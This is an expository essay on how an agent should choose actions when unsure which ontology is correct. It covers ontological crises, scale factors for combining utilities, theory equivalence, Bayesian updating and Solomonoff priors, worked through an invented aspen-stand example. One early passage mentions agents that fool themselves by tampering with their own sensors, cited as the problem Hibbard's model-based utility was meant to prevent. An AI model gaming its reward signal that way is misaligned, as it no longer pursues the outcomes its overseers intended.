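# Choosing actions under uncertainty about which ontology is correct

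## The decision problem and a worked example

Researchers on artificial agents use "ontology" or "world model" to mean a model of the world that specifies which things and states exist. In the ontology of classical physics, for example, atoms have definite positions and speeds, while in that of quantum physics, atoms of that kind are not among the basic items. An agent can be unsure which of several ontologies is correct. This uncertainty is harder to act on than ordinary doubt about the facts, because goals usually refer to things such as trees, coins or people, and a thing that exists in one ontology may be missing from another or be only a part of something larger there. The agent must then act even though its models differ on what there is to care about as well as on what will happen.

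One form of the difficulty arises when an agent replaces its ontology. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) introduced the term "ontological crisis" for when an agent adopts a new model in which its old goal is undefined. Wei Dai's essay *Ontological Crisis in Humans* describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house and whose goal takes everyday objects as input. A prankster replaces the robot's world model with one that contains only particles. The goal then receives the wrong kind of input, and the controlling program crashes.

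An agent that is still undecided between two ontologies has to act without knowing which is correct. Much of the theory for this situation comes from philosophical work on moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral theory or set of values is correct, rather than about the facts.

### Credence, utility and expected utility

A credence is the probability that an agent assigns to a claim. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. To find an action's expected utility, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by their credence in that outcome given the action, then adds up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a physician must choose among three drugs for a skin complaint. Drug A will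 relieve the complaint without curing it (utility 90). Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely (utility 100) and the other will kill the patient (utility −100), but the physician cannot tell which is which. B and C therefore each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, compared with 90 for A. The physician should prescribe A, despite knowing that either B or C would be better.

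Utilities carry less information than they seem to, because their zero point and unit are arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to build them from choices between lotteries. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must get 0.75. If Amsterdam instead gets 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must get 4. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit record the same temperatures.

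This freedom is harmless when there is only one traveller, but it prevents comparisons between two. Both may have exactly the preferences just described, even though Cardiff delights one and is merely the least bad option for the other. Their choices between lotteries don't show how many of the first traveller's units equal one of the second's. An agent with two ontologies has the same problem when it compares its own utilities across them.

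The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four problems for expected utility: infinite values, incomparable goods, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. All four can arise within a single ontology, and an agent that faces none of them still faces the difficulty about units.

### Several ontologies, one set of policies

In Leonard Savage's classic version of the theory, the agent has one list of possible states of the world, and an act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. All the agent's uncertainty concerns which state on the list is the actual one. An agent with rival ontologies has several lists, in different vocabularies. For each candidate ontology i it has:

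- a state space S_i, where each state is a full account, in the terms of that ontology, of how the world turns out;
- a utility function U_i, which assigns numbers to the states in S_i and to nothing else;
- a credence p_i that ontology i is correct, with all the credences adding up to 1.

The agent has the same set of actions and the same set of possible observations under every candidate ontology. De Blanc treats both sets as fixed properties of the agent's embodiment. A robot, for example, has the same camera after its beliefs about physics change. A policy, written π, is a rule that specifies what the agent does after each possible series of observations. "Dig a trench; if the roots are joined, thin lightly; if not, cut the old stems" is a policy, and an agent can follow it whichever ontology is correct.

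Because the policies are common to all, every ontology can supply a value for each of them. Let P_i(s | π) be the probability of state s if ontology i is correct and the agent follows π. The value of the policy under that ontology is

V_i(π) = Σ P_i(s | π) · U_i(s), summing over all states s in S_i.

This is plain expected utility, in ontology i's own units. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gave an early formal precedent. Hibbard wanted agents that would not fool themselves by tampering with their own sensors, and so attached utility to the internal states of a learned model instead of to the observations. Many sequences of internal states may fit one history of actions and observations, so the agent weights the utility of each sequence by its probability given that history. The result is a value for the history itself, which the agent can then use to compare courses of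 action. Hibbard's agent carries out this calculation only for the single most probable model. An agent that wants to take account of several models has to combine their values, and the general form for doing so is

Score(π) = Σ p_i · w_i · V_i(π), summing over all candidate ontologies i.

The scale factor w_i is a positive number that converts the utility units of ontology i into a common unit. The formula needs it because the units of U_i are arbitrary. If we replace U_i by a·U_i + b, with a > 0, then V_i(π) becomes a·V_i(π) + b for every policy, since the probabilities of the states add up to 1. The best policy within ontology i stays the same. In the score, the constant b adds p_i · w_i · b to every policy, so it cannot change the ranking. But the multiplier a can change it by making ontology i count for more or less against the others, even though U_i and a·U_i describe the same preferences.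 Only the ratios between scale factors matter, so an agent with n candidate ontologies still has n − 1 numbers to find after it has settled its credences and its preferences within each ontology.

The agent can legitimately pool all the state spaces into one long list and apply Savage's theory to the whole, but this doesn't supply the missing numbers. The agent now needs one utility function for the combined list and has only a separate one for each state space. Savage's construction gets its common scale from acts that deliver the same outcome in different states, including acts that deliver one outcome in every state. Such acts may not exist when outcomes belong to particular ontologies. For example, no act can result in "forty healthy trees" in an ontology where the whole wood is one tree.

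The score also depends on p_i and w_i only through their product. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* illustrates the extreme case with a machine whose task is to make as much diamond as possible. One version gives zero probability to universes made of quarks. Another believes in such universes but assigns the same utility to everything that could happen in them. The two behave identically, so an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an agent that neglects an ontology disbelieves it or has found nothing in it to value.

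### The steward of the aspen stand

In an invented example, a landowner tells a steward to help the trees in an aspen stand. Aspens send up new stems from their roots, so a grove that looks like many trees may be a single organism. The steward gives credence 0.8 to ontology A, in which each stem is a separate tree and utility is the number of healthy stems. The steward gives the remaining 0.2 to ontology B, in which the stems are one organism with shared roots and utility depends on how well that organism does.

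The steward can choose among three policies. Policy X is to cut the old stems, which makes room for many young ones but starves the root if B is correct. Policy Y is to thin lightly, and policy Z is to neglect the stand. The steward has marked each policy out of ten under each ontology. The scale factor w_A is 1 and the other is k, so the steward multiplies every mark under B by k before adding it in.

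| Policy | Value in A (credence 0.8) | Value in B (credence 0.2) | Score if k = 0.1 | Score if k = 1 | Score if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: cut old stems | 10 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Y: light thinning | 8 | 10 | 6.6 | 8.4 | 26.4 |
| Z: neglect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Policy X scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × k × 0 = 8, whatever k is. Policy Y scores 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × k × 10 = 6.4 + 2k. So Y scores higher than X only when k is greater than 0.8, and the two tie when k is 0.8.

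The three values of k in the table could arise solely from the scale used to record the organism's vigour. If the steward recorded vigour as a fraction between 0 and 1 instead of in marks out of ten, the raw sum would be the one for k = 0.1, and the steward would cut. If the steward used a percentage, the raw sum would be the one for k = 10, and the steward would thin. The preferences within B are the same on all three scales. A steward who adds up the marks out of ten without rescaling them is in effect choosing k = 1, with no better reason than a habit of marking that way.

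Some conclusions hold for any choice of units. Policy Y is better than Z under both ontologies, so no positive scale factor could make neglect the best option. Units matter where the ontologies rank the policies differently, because a higher credence in one ontology can offset a larger scale factor on the other. If the steward's credence in A rose from 0.8 to 0.9, light thinning would be the best option only with k above 1.8. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty call this difficulty with units the problem of intertheoretic comparisons. A utilitarian theory and a theory that forbids killing may each rank every option clearly without settling whether four extra deaths on the first theory are worse than one forbidden killing on the second.

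### Translating one utility function into every ontology

The steward's problem arises because U_A and U_B come from separate sources, whereas de Blanc proposed deriving the utility functions for all ontologies from a single one. De Blanc expected that, in practice, an agent would have a probability distribution over many ontologies, which its programmer might specify compactly as members of a single mathematical family. The programmer would write a utility function for one concrete ontology that people understand, and an automatic procedure would translate it into all the others before anyone switched the agent on. The agent would then start with a complete utility function and never face an ontological crisis.

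De Blanc worked out how to translate utilities from an old ontology, O_0, to a new one, O_1, when each has a finite number of hidden states. A map φ assigns each state of O_1 a probability distribution over the states of O_0. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities. To find φ, a search program also constructs a map in the opposite direction and adjusts the two maps until each model simulates the other as closely as possible in how actions change the state and in what the agent would observe.

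In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The search started from random values, so different runs produced different maps. The best of ten runs matched each end with the same end in the old model and split the new middle position almost evenly between the two old interior ones. The translated utility function gave 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to everything else, as most people would expect.

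If this worked in general, the agent could set every scale factor w_i to 1, because a translated utility is an average of old utilities and so is already in the old units. Arbital describes a simpler case, in which an agent considers only universes made of classical atoms, counts the carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms in each, and weights the counts by probability. This agent is uncertain among a vast number of hypotheses, but it doesn't need to convert between units because every hypothesis contains the same kind of thing to count.

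De Blanc described the method as ad hoc, defined only for a certain class of ontologies, and computationally intractable for large ones. De Blanc also asked whether to keep distinguishing uncertainty about the model from uncertainty about the state within it.

### Where translation gives no answer, or too many

A translation can fail because the new ontology contains nothing that fits. Hibbard's agents carry a specification of what they value, such as "John Smith is healthy", and look for a matching structure in whatever model they learn. If they find none, they fail or keep searching. The old utility function may also have already had gaps that translation cannot fill. *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*, by Wei Dai, argues that human values are undefined for some states even in the everyday world model they normally apply to, for instance when the number of people involved becomes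 enormous.

Hibbard notes the opposite problem, that several variables may fit one specification. In Arbital's example, a machine that values diamond learns about neutrons and must decide whether carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. Its old utility function did not distinguish carbon atoms by their neutrons, so it does not settle the question. *Do You Know What I Mean?* (2025), a paper in decision theory, studies agents whose languages divide up the world differently. An event that one agent describes may have no exact counterpart in another agent's language, or in the same agent's language at a different time. The paper's main axiom is that the best translation is the one with the smallest range of meaning, but that range can still contain more than one meaning.

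*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives exact conditions under which translation must succeed. Two agents make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world but explain them by different hidden variables. Given the value of either agent's hidden variable, the two parts are independent. The first agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the second agent's, whichever variable the second agent uses, if and only if each part alone determines the first agent's variable. The "only if" half holds because the second agent could use either observable part as its hidden variable, so the first agent's variable must be a function of each part.

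Temperature in a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting the conditions. Any sizeable portion of the gas reveals it, and given the temperature, well-separated portions are nearly independent. A utility function that depends only on temperature would therefore carry over, at least approximately, to any rival model within the theorem's scope. Wentworth and Lorell stress that such variables do not always exist. In the aspen stand, the species of the trees is a good candidate, since any patch of the wood reveals it. But the steward's goal depends on the number of separate trees, which is not a good candidate because one patch does not show how many trees stand in the next.

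The goal "help the trees" can be translated into ontology B in at least two ways. If it becomes "maximise healthy stems", B has the same goal and units as A. If it becomes "keep the organism healthy", B has its own units. The table uses the second reading. A steward who cannot decide between the readings can list ontology B twice, once with each utility function, and divide the credence in B between the two entries. This adds a candidate to the list, but the steward still has to decide how to choose an action.

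The proposed answers fall into a few families. Committing means acting as if one candidate ontology, usually the most probable, were certain, in which case the steward would cut the old stems. The alternative is hedging, which lets more than one candidate influence the action. Its simplest form is averaging, which means choosing the policy with the highest score after fixing the scale factors, either by a reference point with the same value in every ontology or by the spread of each ontology's utilities over the possible policies. Bargaining treats the candidates as parties with claims on the outcome, and either looks for a policy they could all accept or divides the available resources among them. Cautious rules compare policies by how badly each could turn out under any ontology the agent takes seriously. Keeping options open means preferring actions that the agent can still reverse or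 adjust after learning more, so the steward would leave the stems uncut until someone has dug down to look at the roots.

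## When two world models count as different ontologies

The steward of the aspen stand began with two candidate ontologies but could have listed ontology B twice, once for each reading of "help the trees". Before an agent divides its credence among candidates, it needs a way to tell whether two of them are different or are one model in two notations. The count matters most to an agent that commits to its most probable candidate, because splitting one candidate into two can change which one is most probable.

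### Four relations between models

De Blanc's finite models are simple enough that we can define exactly how two of them may be related. Each model consists of hidden states, the probabilities of moving between them after each action, and the probabilities of each observation.

Two models are isomorphic, meaning they differ only by relabelling, if their states match one to one and all of these chances are the same. A steward who numbers the stems from the east and one who numbers them from the west have isomorphic models. De Blanc required that translations between ontologies ignore such labels. But when the states are relabelled, the utility function must be relabelled too. A robot with the goal "stand at position 4" would walk to the wrong end of its corridor if someone reversed the numbering without changing the goal.

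One model refines another if it splits the other's states more finely, and the cruder model is called a coarse-graining of the finer one. Suppose a second model of the four-position corridor also records whether a lamp in a distant room is on. It has eight states instead of four, but the robot never sees the lamp, so dropping it changes no prediction. Merging the corridor's two interior positions into a single "middle" does change predictions. A step to the right leads to the end from only one of those positions, so the merged model has to assign a single chance to both, say one half. If a robot starts at the left end and takes three steps right, the merged model gives it a 3/4 chance of being at the right end, while in the original model it is certain to be there. Merging preserves predictions if the merged states all have the same chances of each observation and the same chances of moving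 into each of the new, larger states.

Two models can also posit different entities but make the same predictions. In ontology C, shared roots join the aspen stems, as in B, but each stem is a separate tree. No amount of digging would distinguish B from C. *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (Weatherall 2018) gives an example from quantum theory. Particles always have definite positions in Bohmian mechanics and never do in the standard formulation, yet specialists widely believe that the two predict the same measurements.

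Suppose two agents make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, and each explains those parts with a hidden variable. If both variables meet Wentworth and Lorell's conditions for guaranteed translation, each determines the other, so the agents can differ only in how they label the variables' values.

Finally, two models may make different predictions. Someone who digs should find separate roots if A is correct and joined roots if B is. Likewise, a robot that takes three steps from the left end sees the right end in de Blanc's corridor of four positions but not in the corridor of five.

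### Definitional and Morita equivalence

Models that make different predictions are plainly different. It is harder to tell whether theories that make the same predictions are the same, and philosophers of science have looked for formal tests of equivalence for these cases. The tests treat a theory as a vocabulary and a set of axioms.

Two theories are definitionally equivalent if the terms of each can be defined in the other and, with those definitions added, the same statements follow from both. Barrett and Halvorson (2015), in *Morita Equivalence*, give the theory of linear orders as an example. It can be written with "less than" as the basic term, defining x ≤ y as "x < y or x = y", or with "less than or equal to" as the basic term, defining x < y as "x ≤ y and x ≠ y".

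Definitions like these add new terms but no new kinds of thing. Morita equivalence is a broader test that also allows definitions of new kinds, which logicians call sorts. A new sort can consist of:

- ordered pairs of old things;
- two old sorts pooled into one;
- the old things that meet some condition;
- groups of old things, where some relation determines which belong together.

Barrett and Halvorson describe a pair of theories that fails the definitional test. One theory has a single sort and two predicates, p and q. Its axioms are that everything is p or q, that nothing is both, and that there is at least one of each. The other theory has two sorts and no axioms. Both amount to the claim that there are two kinds of thing. They are not definitionally equivalent, because they have different sorts, but they are Morita equivalent. From the first theory, we can define one sort for the things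 that are p and another for the things that are q. From the second, we can combine the two sorts into one and define p and q by which sort a thing came from.

Suppose ontology C has one sort, stems, and a relation that groups stems by shared roots. Ontology B has two sorts, stems and organisms, and a function that assigns each stem to its organism, with at least one stem to every organism. We can define an organism in C as a group of stems that share roots, and we can define two stems in B as sharing roots if they belong to the same organism. With these definitions added, the two theories have the same consequences, so they are Morita equivalent, though not definitionally equivalent.

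### Why formal equivalence is not enough for an agent with values

Suppose an agent's utility is the number of living trees, it looks after a grove of forty stems on one root system, and an organism lives as long as any of its stems does. Under C the grove has a utility of 40, and felling all but one stem reduces it to 1. Under B the utility is 1 both before and after the felling. The agent should therefore prevent the felling if C is correct but has no reason to if B is, even though either vocabulary can express both counts. The agent's utility depends on which things count as trees, and Morita equivalence does not. There is also a logical objection to the test. *Morita Equivalence* relies on the claim that newly defined sorts add no content to a theory, which *On Morita Equivalence and Interpretability* (2019) argues is probably false.

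Formal tests can even count theories about unrelated subjects as equivalent. In Weatherall's example, the mathematics of Brownian motion applies both to a grain of pollen in a fluid and to stock prices. Swapping "position" for "price" turns one theory into the other, but an investor cares only about the theory of prices. Teitel (2021) argues more generally in *What Theoretical Equivalence Could Not Be* that people can use any sentence or mathematical object to represent almost anything. A community could use "all dogs have fleas" to mean that all philosophers have fleas. A purely mathematical comparison therefore cannot show that two theories have the same content. *Definable categorical equivalence* proposes supplementing the formal tests with conditions that preserve interpretation. Those conditions would distinguish the pollen theory from the stock-price theory, but they would not determine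 which differences of interpretation matter to an agent.

The formal tests are too strict for some agents. In the usual version of Newton's theory, a gravitational field makes bodies accelerate. In another version there is no such field, and bodies follow the straightest paths through curved spacetime. Weatherall reports an argument by the philosopher Clark Glymour that the two are not equivalent, because many different gravitational fields correspond to a single curved spacetime. But the masses and trajectories are the same in both versions, so an agent that cares only about where bodies go has no reason to list them as separate candidates.

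### A criterion based on the values of policies

A test designed for agents would compare what models imply for the agents' choices. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, has a precedent for this. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) argued that an agent should distinguish between two models only if they give different results for the policies and value calculations it will use them for. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) studied models that give every policy the correct expected total of future rewards, with later rewards discounted. It proved that any policy optimal in such a model is also optimal in the real environment. The model can be wrong about details that do not affect reward, such as the background of an image.

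This definition assumes that the models share one set of states and one scale of reward. Rival ontologies share neither, but they do share policies. So we can say that two models, each with its utility function, are the same candidate if there are numbers a > 0 and b such that

V_j(π) = a · V_i(π) + b for every policy π.

The criterion handles the earlier cases well. Relabelled models count as one candidate, provided the utility function is relabelled to match. The corridor models with and without the lamp count as one candidate unless the agent cares about the lamp. B and C count as two because the felling lowers V_C and leaves V_B unchanged. Listing the same policy twice makes no difference.

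Grimm and colleagues constructed two models that give the same value to every policy with a fixed action for each state, but different values to some policies that choose at random. This is possible because, in these models, an agent with fixed actions can never go back and forth between two states, while one that chooses at random can. If policies can depend on the whole series of observations, models that agree on every non-random policy also agree on the random ones. Choosing actions at random is then equivalent to picking a non-random policy at random, so its value is an average of the values of those policies.

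The number of candidates also depends on what the agent can do. Grimm and colleagues showed in 2020 that enlarging the set of policies can shrink, but never enlarge, the set of models that count as equivalent. For example, a steward who cares only about stems might have two models in which the stems fare identically but the roots are joined in only one. If the steward has no spade and cannot inspect the roots, the models count as one candidate. A spade lets the steward follow the policy "thin if the roots are joined, cut if not", which leads to thinning in one model and cutting in the other. The models now give that policy different values, so they count as two candidates.

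For learning, however, the criterion can treat too many models as equivalent. Suppose one model gives a 0.9 chance of frost tonight, and the right treatment tomorrow is worth 1 after frost and 9 after a mild night. A second model gives a 0.1 chance of frost, and the right treatment is worth 9 after frost and 1 after a mild night. In both models, choosing correctly after either kind of night adds 0.9 to expected utility, so every policy has the same value under both. Yet if the agent starts with equal credence in the two models and frost comes, its credence in the first should rise to 0.9. The agent can treat the two models as one when planning, but it needs to keep them separate to update its credences.

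Rescaling can hide a real difference in stakes. Suppose two models both measure utility in healthy stems, with a scale factor of 1, but the second has a hundred times as many stems at stake, so that V_2 = 100 · V_1. They rank the policies identically, so they count as one candidate. If their credences are 0.09 and 0.01, an agent that only added the credences would give V_1 a weight of 0.1 in the overall score. The correct weight is 0.09 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.09, more than ten times as much. An agent that merges models should therefore multiply each credence by the model's scale factor and by a, its multiplier on V_1 (here 1 and 100), before adding.

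### Whether an ontology can be true or false

Giving an ontology a credence means treating it as something that could be true. This is easy to accept for A and B, since digging would show which is right, but it is much less clear for B and C.

Carnap (1950), in *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, distinguished two kinds of question about existence. "Is there a white piece of paper on my desk?" is an internal question, which anyone who has adopted the ordinary language of things can answer by looking. Whether the world of things is real is an external question, and Carnap thought it had no true or false answer. People can only decide whether to use the language, based on practical considerations such as efficiency and simplicity. The language's success is a reason to use it but not evidence that things are real. Observations can also affect the decision. Carnap suggested that if investigators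 confirmed that a ball had moved out of a sealed box at a séance, it might be advisable to describe space with four coordinates instead of three.

On this view the steward can have a credence about whether the roots are joined. If they are, there is no further fact about whether B or C is correct, and the steward just picks a vocabulary. That is awkward for an agent with values, because the reasons for picking a vocabulary have nothing to do with what is worth protecting. Records of one organism may be easier to keep than records of forty stems, but that does not show that felling thirty-nine of them is no loss. The agent has to decide separately what it values, or what it protects will depend on which vocabulary was more convenient.

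Quine (1951), in *On Carnap's Views on Ontology*, replied that the distinction depends on notation. He took external questions to be about whole categories ("are there numbers?") and internal ones to be about subclasses ("are there prime numbers?"). But whether something is a whole category depends on the language. In a language with special variables for numbers, "are there numbers?" covers everything those variables range over, but in a language with one kind of variable for everything, numbers are just a subclass. Similarly, in the pair of theories in *Morita Equivalence*, the things that are p are a subclass in one theory and a whole sort in the other. Quine also rejected Carnap's sharp line between truths of meaning and truths of fact. Without that line, questions of ontology are continuous with those of natural science, and we should accept whatever entities our best overall theory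 needs. Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, argues that Quine's reply leaves Carnap's central points untouched.

If Quine is right, a credence in an ontology makes as much sense as a credence in a scientific theory. But evidence will not help the steward choose between B and C. Every possible observation is as probable under B as under C, so by Bayes' rule the ratio of the steward's credences in them never changes. That ratio has to come from the steward's prior, perhaps on grounds of simplicity.

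The philosopher Eli Hirsch defends a view called quantifier variance, on which "there is" can have several meanings and none is uniquely correct. In a world with two particles, someone who believes that any two things make up a third will count three things, and someone who denies this will count two. According to Hirsch, each speaks truly in their own language and could translate what the other says, so the dispute is only verbal. He thinks the world is the same however people describe it, so language does not create the particles.

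On Hirsch's view, giving B a credence of 0.8 and C 0.2 is like being 80% confident in kilometres and 20% in miles. The steward may know everything about the grove and still be unsure whether "help the trees" is about stems or organisms, but that is uncertainty about the utility function. Realists about ontology answer that one meaning of "there is" may fit the structure of the world better than the others, and that the steward can be uncertain which one does. Barrett and Halvorson (2016), in *From Geometry to Conceptual Relativity*, found a precise sense in which geometry based on points and geometry based on lines are equally correct, but argued that this formal equivalence does not undermine realism.

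The steward can list B and C separately without settling this dispute, because B and C give different values to the same policies. But the dispute affects what the credences mean. A realist can read them as probabilities that the world is a certain way, while a follower of Hirsch can read them only as uncertainty about what the steward's goal refers to.

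## Assigning probabilities to rival ontologies

Ontologies A and B have no states in common, but digging up the aspens' roots would still give evidence for one over the other. Each ontology assigns a probability to what the steward will find, and those probabilities are enough to update the odds between A and B by Bayes' rule.

### Comparing ontologies by what they predict

Suppose an agent follows policy π and observes o. Adding up the probabilities of all the states in S_i in which the agent sees o gives P_i(o | π), the likelihood of the observation under ontology i. This number refers only to the policy and the observation, which every ontology has in common. The agent's new credence in ontology i is

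p_i · P_i(o | π) / Σ p_j · P_j(o | π), summing over all candidate ontologies j.

In a hypothetical test, the steward sends leaves from two distant stems to a laboratory, which compares a few genetic markers and reports a match. If A is correct, the leaves come from different trees, but 10% of such pairs match anyway because neighbouring trees are often related. If B is correct, the leaves come from one organism, and 95% of such pairs match, since only mutations and laboratory errors can prevent a match.

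| | A: separate trees | B: one organism |
|---|---|---|
| Credence before the test | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood of "match" | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Credence × likelihood | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Credence after the test | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The last row divides each product by their sum, 0.27. A report of "no match" would have raised the credence in A to about 0.99. The match also affects the steward's decision, because light thinning now beats cutting for any scale factor k above about 0.08, down from 0.8.

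The steward has to record the evidence in terms that both ontologies share. The steward can write "The report reads 'match'" but not "The two stems belong to one organism," because that assumes the conclusion.

### Why averaging works for predictions

The steward can also use both ontologies to predict the next test. If results for different pairs are independent within each ontology, the chance that a second pair matches is 0.30 × 0.1 + 0.70 × 0.95, or about 0.70. Statisticians call this Bayesian model averaging. The steward doesn't have to translate trees into organisms, because both ontologies assign a probability to the same event.

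*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) describes two guarantees for such averages when an observer predicts a series of outcomes without influencing it. First, if one of the listed models is correct, the averaged predictions converge to that model's predictions with probability 1. The second guarantee concerns log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability a prediction gave to what happened. Whether or not any model is correct, the average's total log loss never exceeds that of model i by more than −log₂ p_i, where p_i is the starting credence in the model, because the average gives any series of outcomes at least p_i times the probability that model i gives it. For ontology B, with a starting credence of 0.2, the limit is 2.3 bits, however many tests the steward runs.

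Rival ontologies share a scale for probabilities, but they may not share one for values. The probabilities that an ontology gives to the possible observations must add up to 1, so nobody can multiply them all by ten, as the steward could when changing the scale for the organism's vigour. Observations also show how well each ontology predicted, but no observation shows how much utility a policy produced in units common to A and B. Luca Zanetti, a philosopher of science, similarly argues that comparing moral theories on a single scale requires a normalization, and that an agent may be unsure which one to use.

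### Ontologies that predict the same observations

In ontology C the stems share roots, as in B, but each stem is a separate tree. Suppose the steward had divided the 0.2 for shared roots into 0.15 for B and 0.05 for C. A match has a likelihood of 0.95 under both, so the test raises their probabilities to about 0.53 and 0.18. The ratio is still 3 to 1, and no later observation will change it.

The agent's choice can depend on this permanent ratio. Suppose the steward has established that the roots are joined and is considering the felling in the forty-stem grove, which destroys 39 trees if C is correct and none if B is. With a scale factor of 1 for both ontologies, the expected loss is 9.75 trees if the steward's credence in C is 0.25, and 0.39 trees if it is 0.01. Two stewards who start with these credences can share every observation they ever make and still disagree about the felling.

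Predictions do not depend on how the steward divides credence between B and C. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) suggests that practical approximations of ideal induction might merge programs whose predictions are identical. A pure predictor would lose nothing by this, but an agent with values would have to keep the utility functions separate, or it would fail to account for the 39 trees.

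Ontologies that make almost the same predictions cause a milder version of the problem. If each observation is 1% more likely under one ontology than under the other, it takes 232 observations to change the odds by a factor of ten.

### Simplicity depends on the language

When evidence cannot separate two ontologies, simplicity is the usual reason for preferring one. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to make this exact. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program. Suppose that someone chooses its input by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The Solomonoff prior of a series of observations x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

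M_U(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(s)), summing over every input s that makes machine U produce x and has no surplus bits at the end,

where ℓ(s) is the length of s in bits. A program of 100 bits contributes 2^(−100), and a program three bits longer contributes an eighth of that. If each ontology is a program that generates observations, the agent can set its prior in proportion to 2^(−L), where L is the length of the shortest program for that ontology.

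These lengths depend on the choice of machine, in effect a choice of programming language. B is short in a language with a built-in command for organisms that have many stems, but longer in one where the only built-in living thing is the single tree, because a programmer has to define such organisms first. The invariance theorem limits the difference. One universal machine can run another's programs after it reads a fixed interpreter c bits long, so no program needs to be more than c bits longer on the first machine than on the second. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes, an additive constant in length becomes a multiplicative constant in probability. Here the factor can be as large as 2^c.

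Such a factor can outweigh all the evidence the steward will ever have. Each match favours B over A by a factor of 9.5, or about 3.2 bits. If a change of language makes B's program 100 bits longer relative to A's, the steward needs 31 matches to get back to the odds that the old language gave before any test. A stand of forty stems provides only twenty separate pairs. Sterkenburg explains why the theorem seems to guarantee more. For two fixed machines, the complexity per observation converges to the same figure as the series of observations grows. But once the series is fixed, one can choose machines that make the difference in complexity as large as one likes.

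Requiring a Solomonoff prior rules out very little. Young cites a result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter that mixing a Solomonoff prior with any other prior that a computer can approximate from below produces another Solomonoff prior. A steward could therefore put 99% of the weight on a computable prior chosen on a hunch and 1% on a Solomonoff prior, and the mixture would still meet the requirement.

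According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), the usual practice in the theory is to rely only on results that hold for every universal machine, with probabilities stated up to a constant factor. This doesn't help with B and C, because a constant factor can turn odds of 3 to 1 into 1 to 3. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) recommends a machine on which the other relevant machines have short interpreters, after which the exact choice matters little, but someone still has to decide which machines are relevant. In the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike considered requiring a short compiler on some reference machine and concluded that this just moves the choice to the reference machine.

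Young studied a prior that spreads credence over all universal machines and proved that this mixture is itself a Solomonoff prior. One must still choose how to weight the machines, which amounts to choosing a language. Data can correct those weights, and the average excess error per item falls to zero as the dataset grows. The total excess error has a finite bound, but bad weights can make that bound arbitrarily large.

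Language dependence does more harm to an agent that acts, because its actions determine what it observes. AIXI is a theoretical agent that uses a Solomonoff prior and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that no invariance theorem holds for AIXI. It explores too little, so it can keep the bias of its prior forever. A steward whose prior favoured an ontology in which any digging kills the whole wood would never dig, and so would never find evidence against that ontology. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that extra exploration reduces the problem. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its credences and acts for a while as if it were the real one. This is risky when a mistake, such as killing the wood, would be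 permanent.

### When the correct ontology is missing from the list

A Solomonoff prior gives some weight to every computable pattern, but no real agent can use it exactly. Sterkenburg proves, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that every computable predictor fails on some computable pattern. For any such predictor, we can build a sequence of zeros and ones by always choosing a next digit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor, but the predictor never learns to predict it.

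An agent should therefore expect its list of ontologies to have gaps. Statisticians call a problem "M-closed" if the process that generates the data is among the models under comparison, and "M-open" if that process is not among them and nobody can write it down. Suppose the correct ontology is D, which the steward has not thought of. In D, the wood consists of several organisms with many stems each, and 40% of pairs match. Ten tests give four matches and six failures.

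The failures raise the odds of A over B from 4 to 1 to about 16,700 to 1. The steward is now almost certain of A, which predicts matches for 10% of pairs, even though 40% matched. Updating by Bayes' rule doesn't expose this problem because it only compares the ontologies on the list. A separate check of fit would expose it, because the chance of at least four matches in ten is about 1.3% under A, and the chance of at most four is about three in a million under B.

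For M-open problems, statisticians often use stacking, which chooses the weights that make the combined predictions fit best. Weights of about 0.65 on A and 0.35 on B would correctly predict matches for 40% of pairs. But 0.35 is not the probability that the wood is one organism, so the steward could not use it as a credence when scoring a policy.

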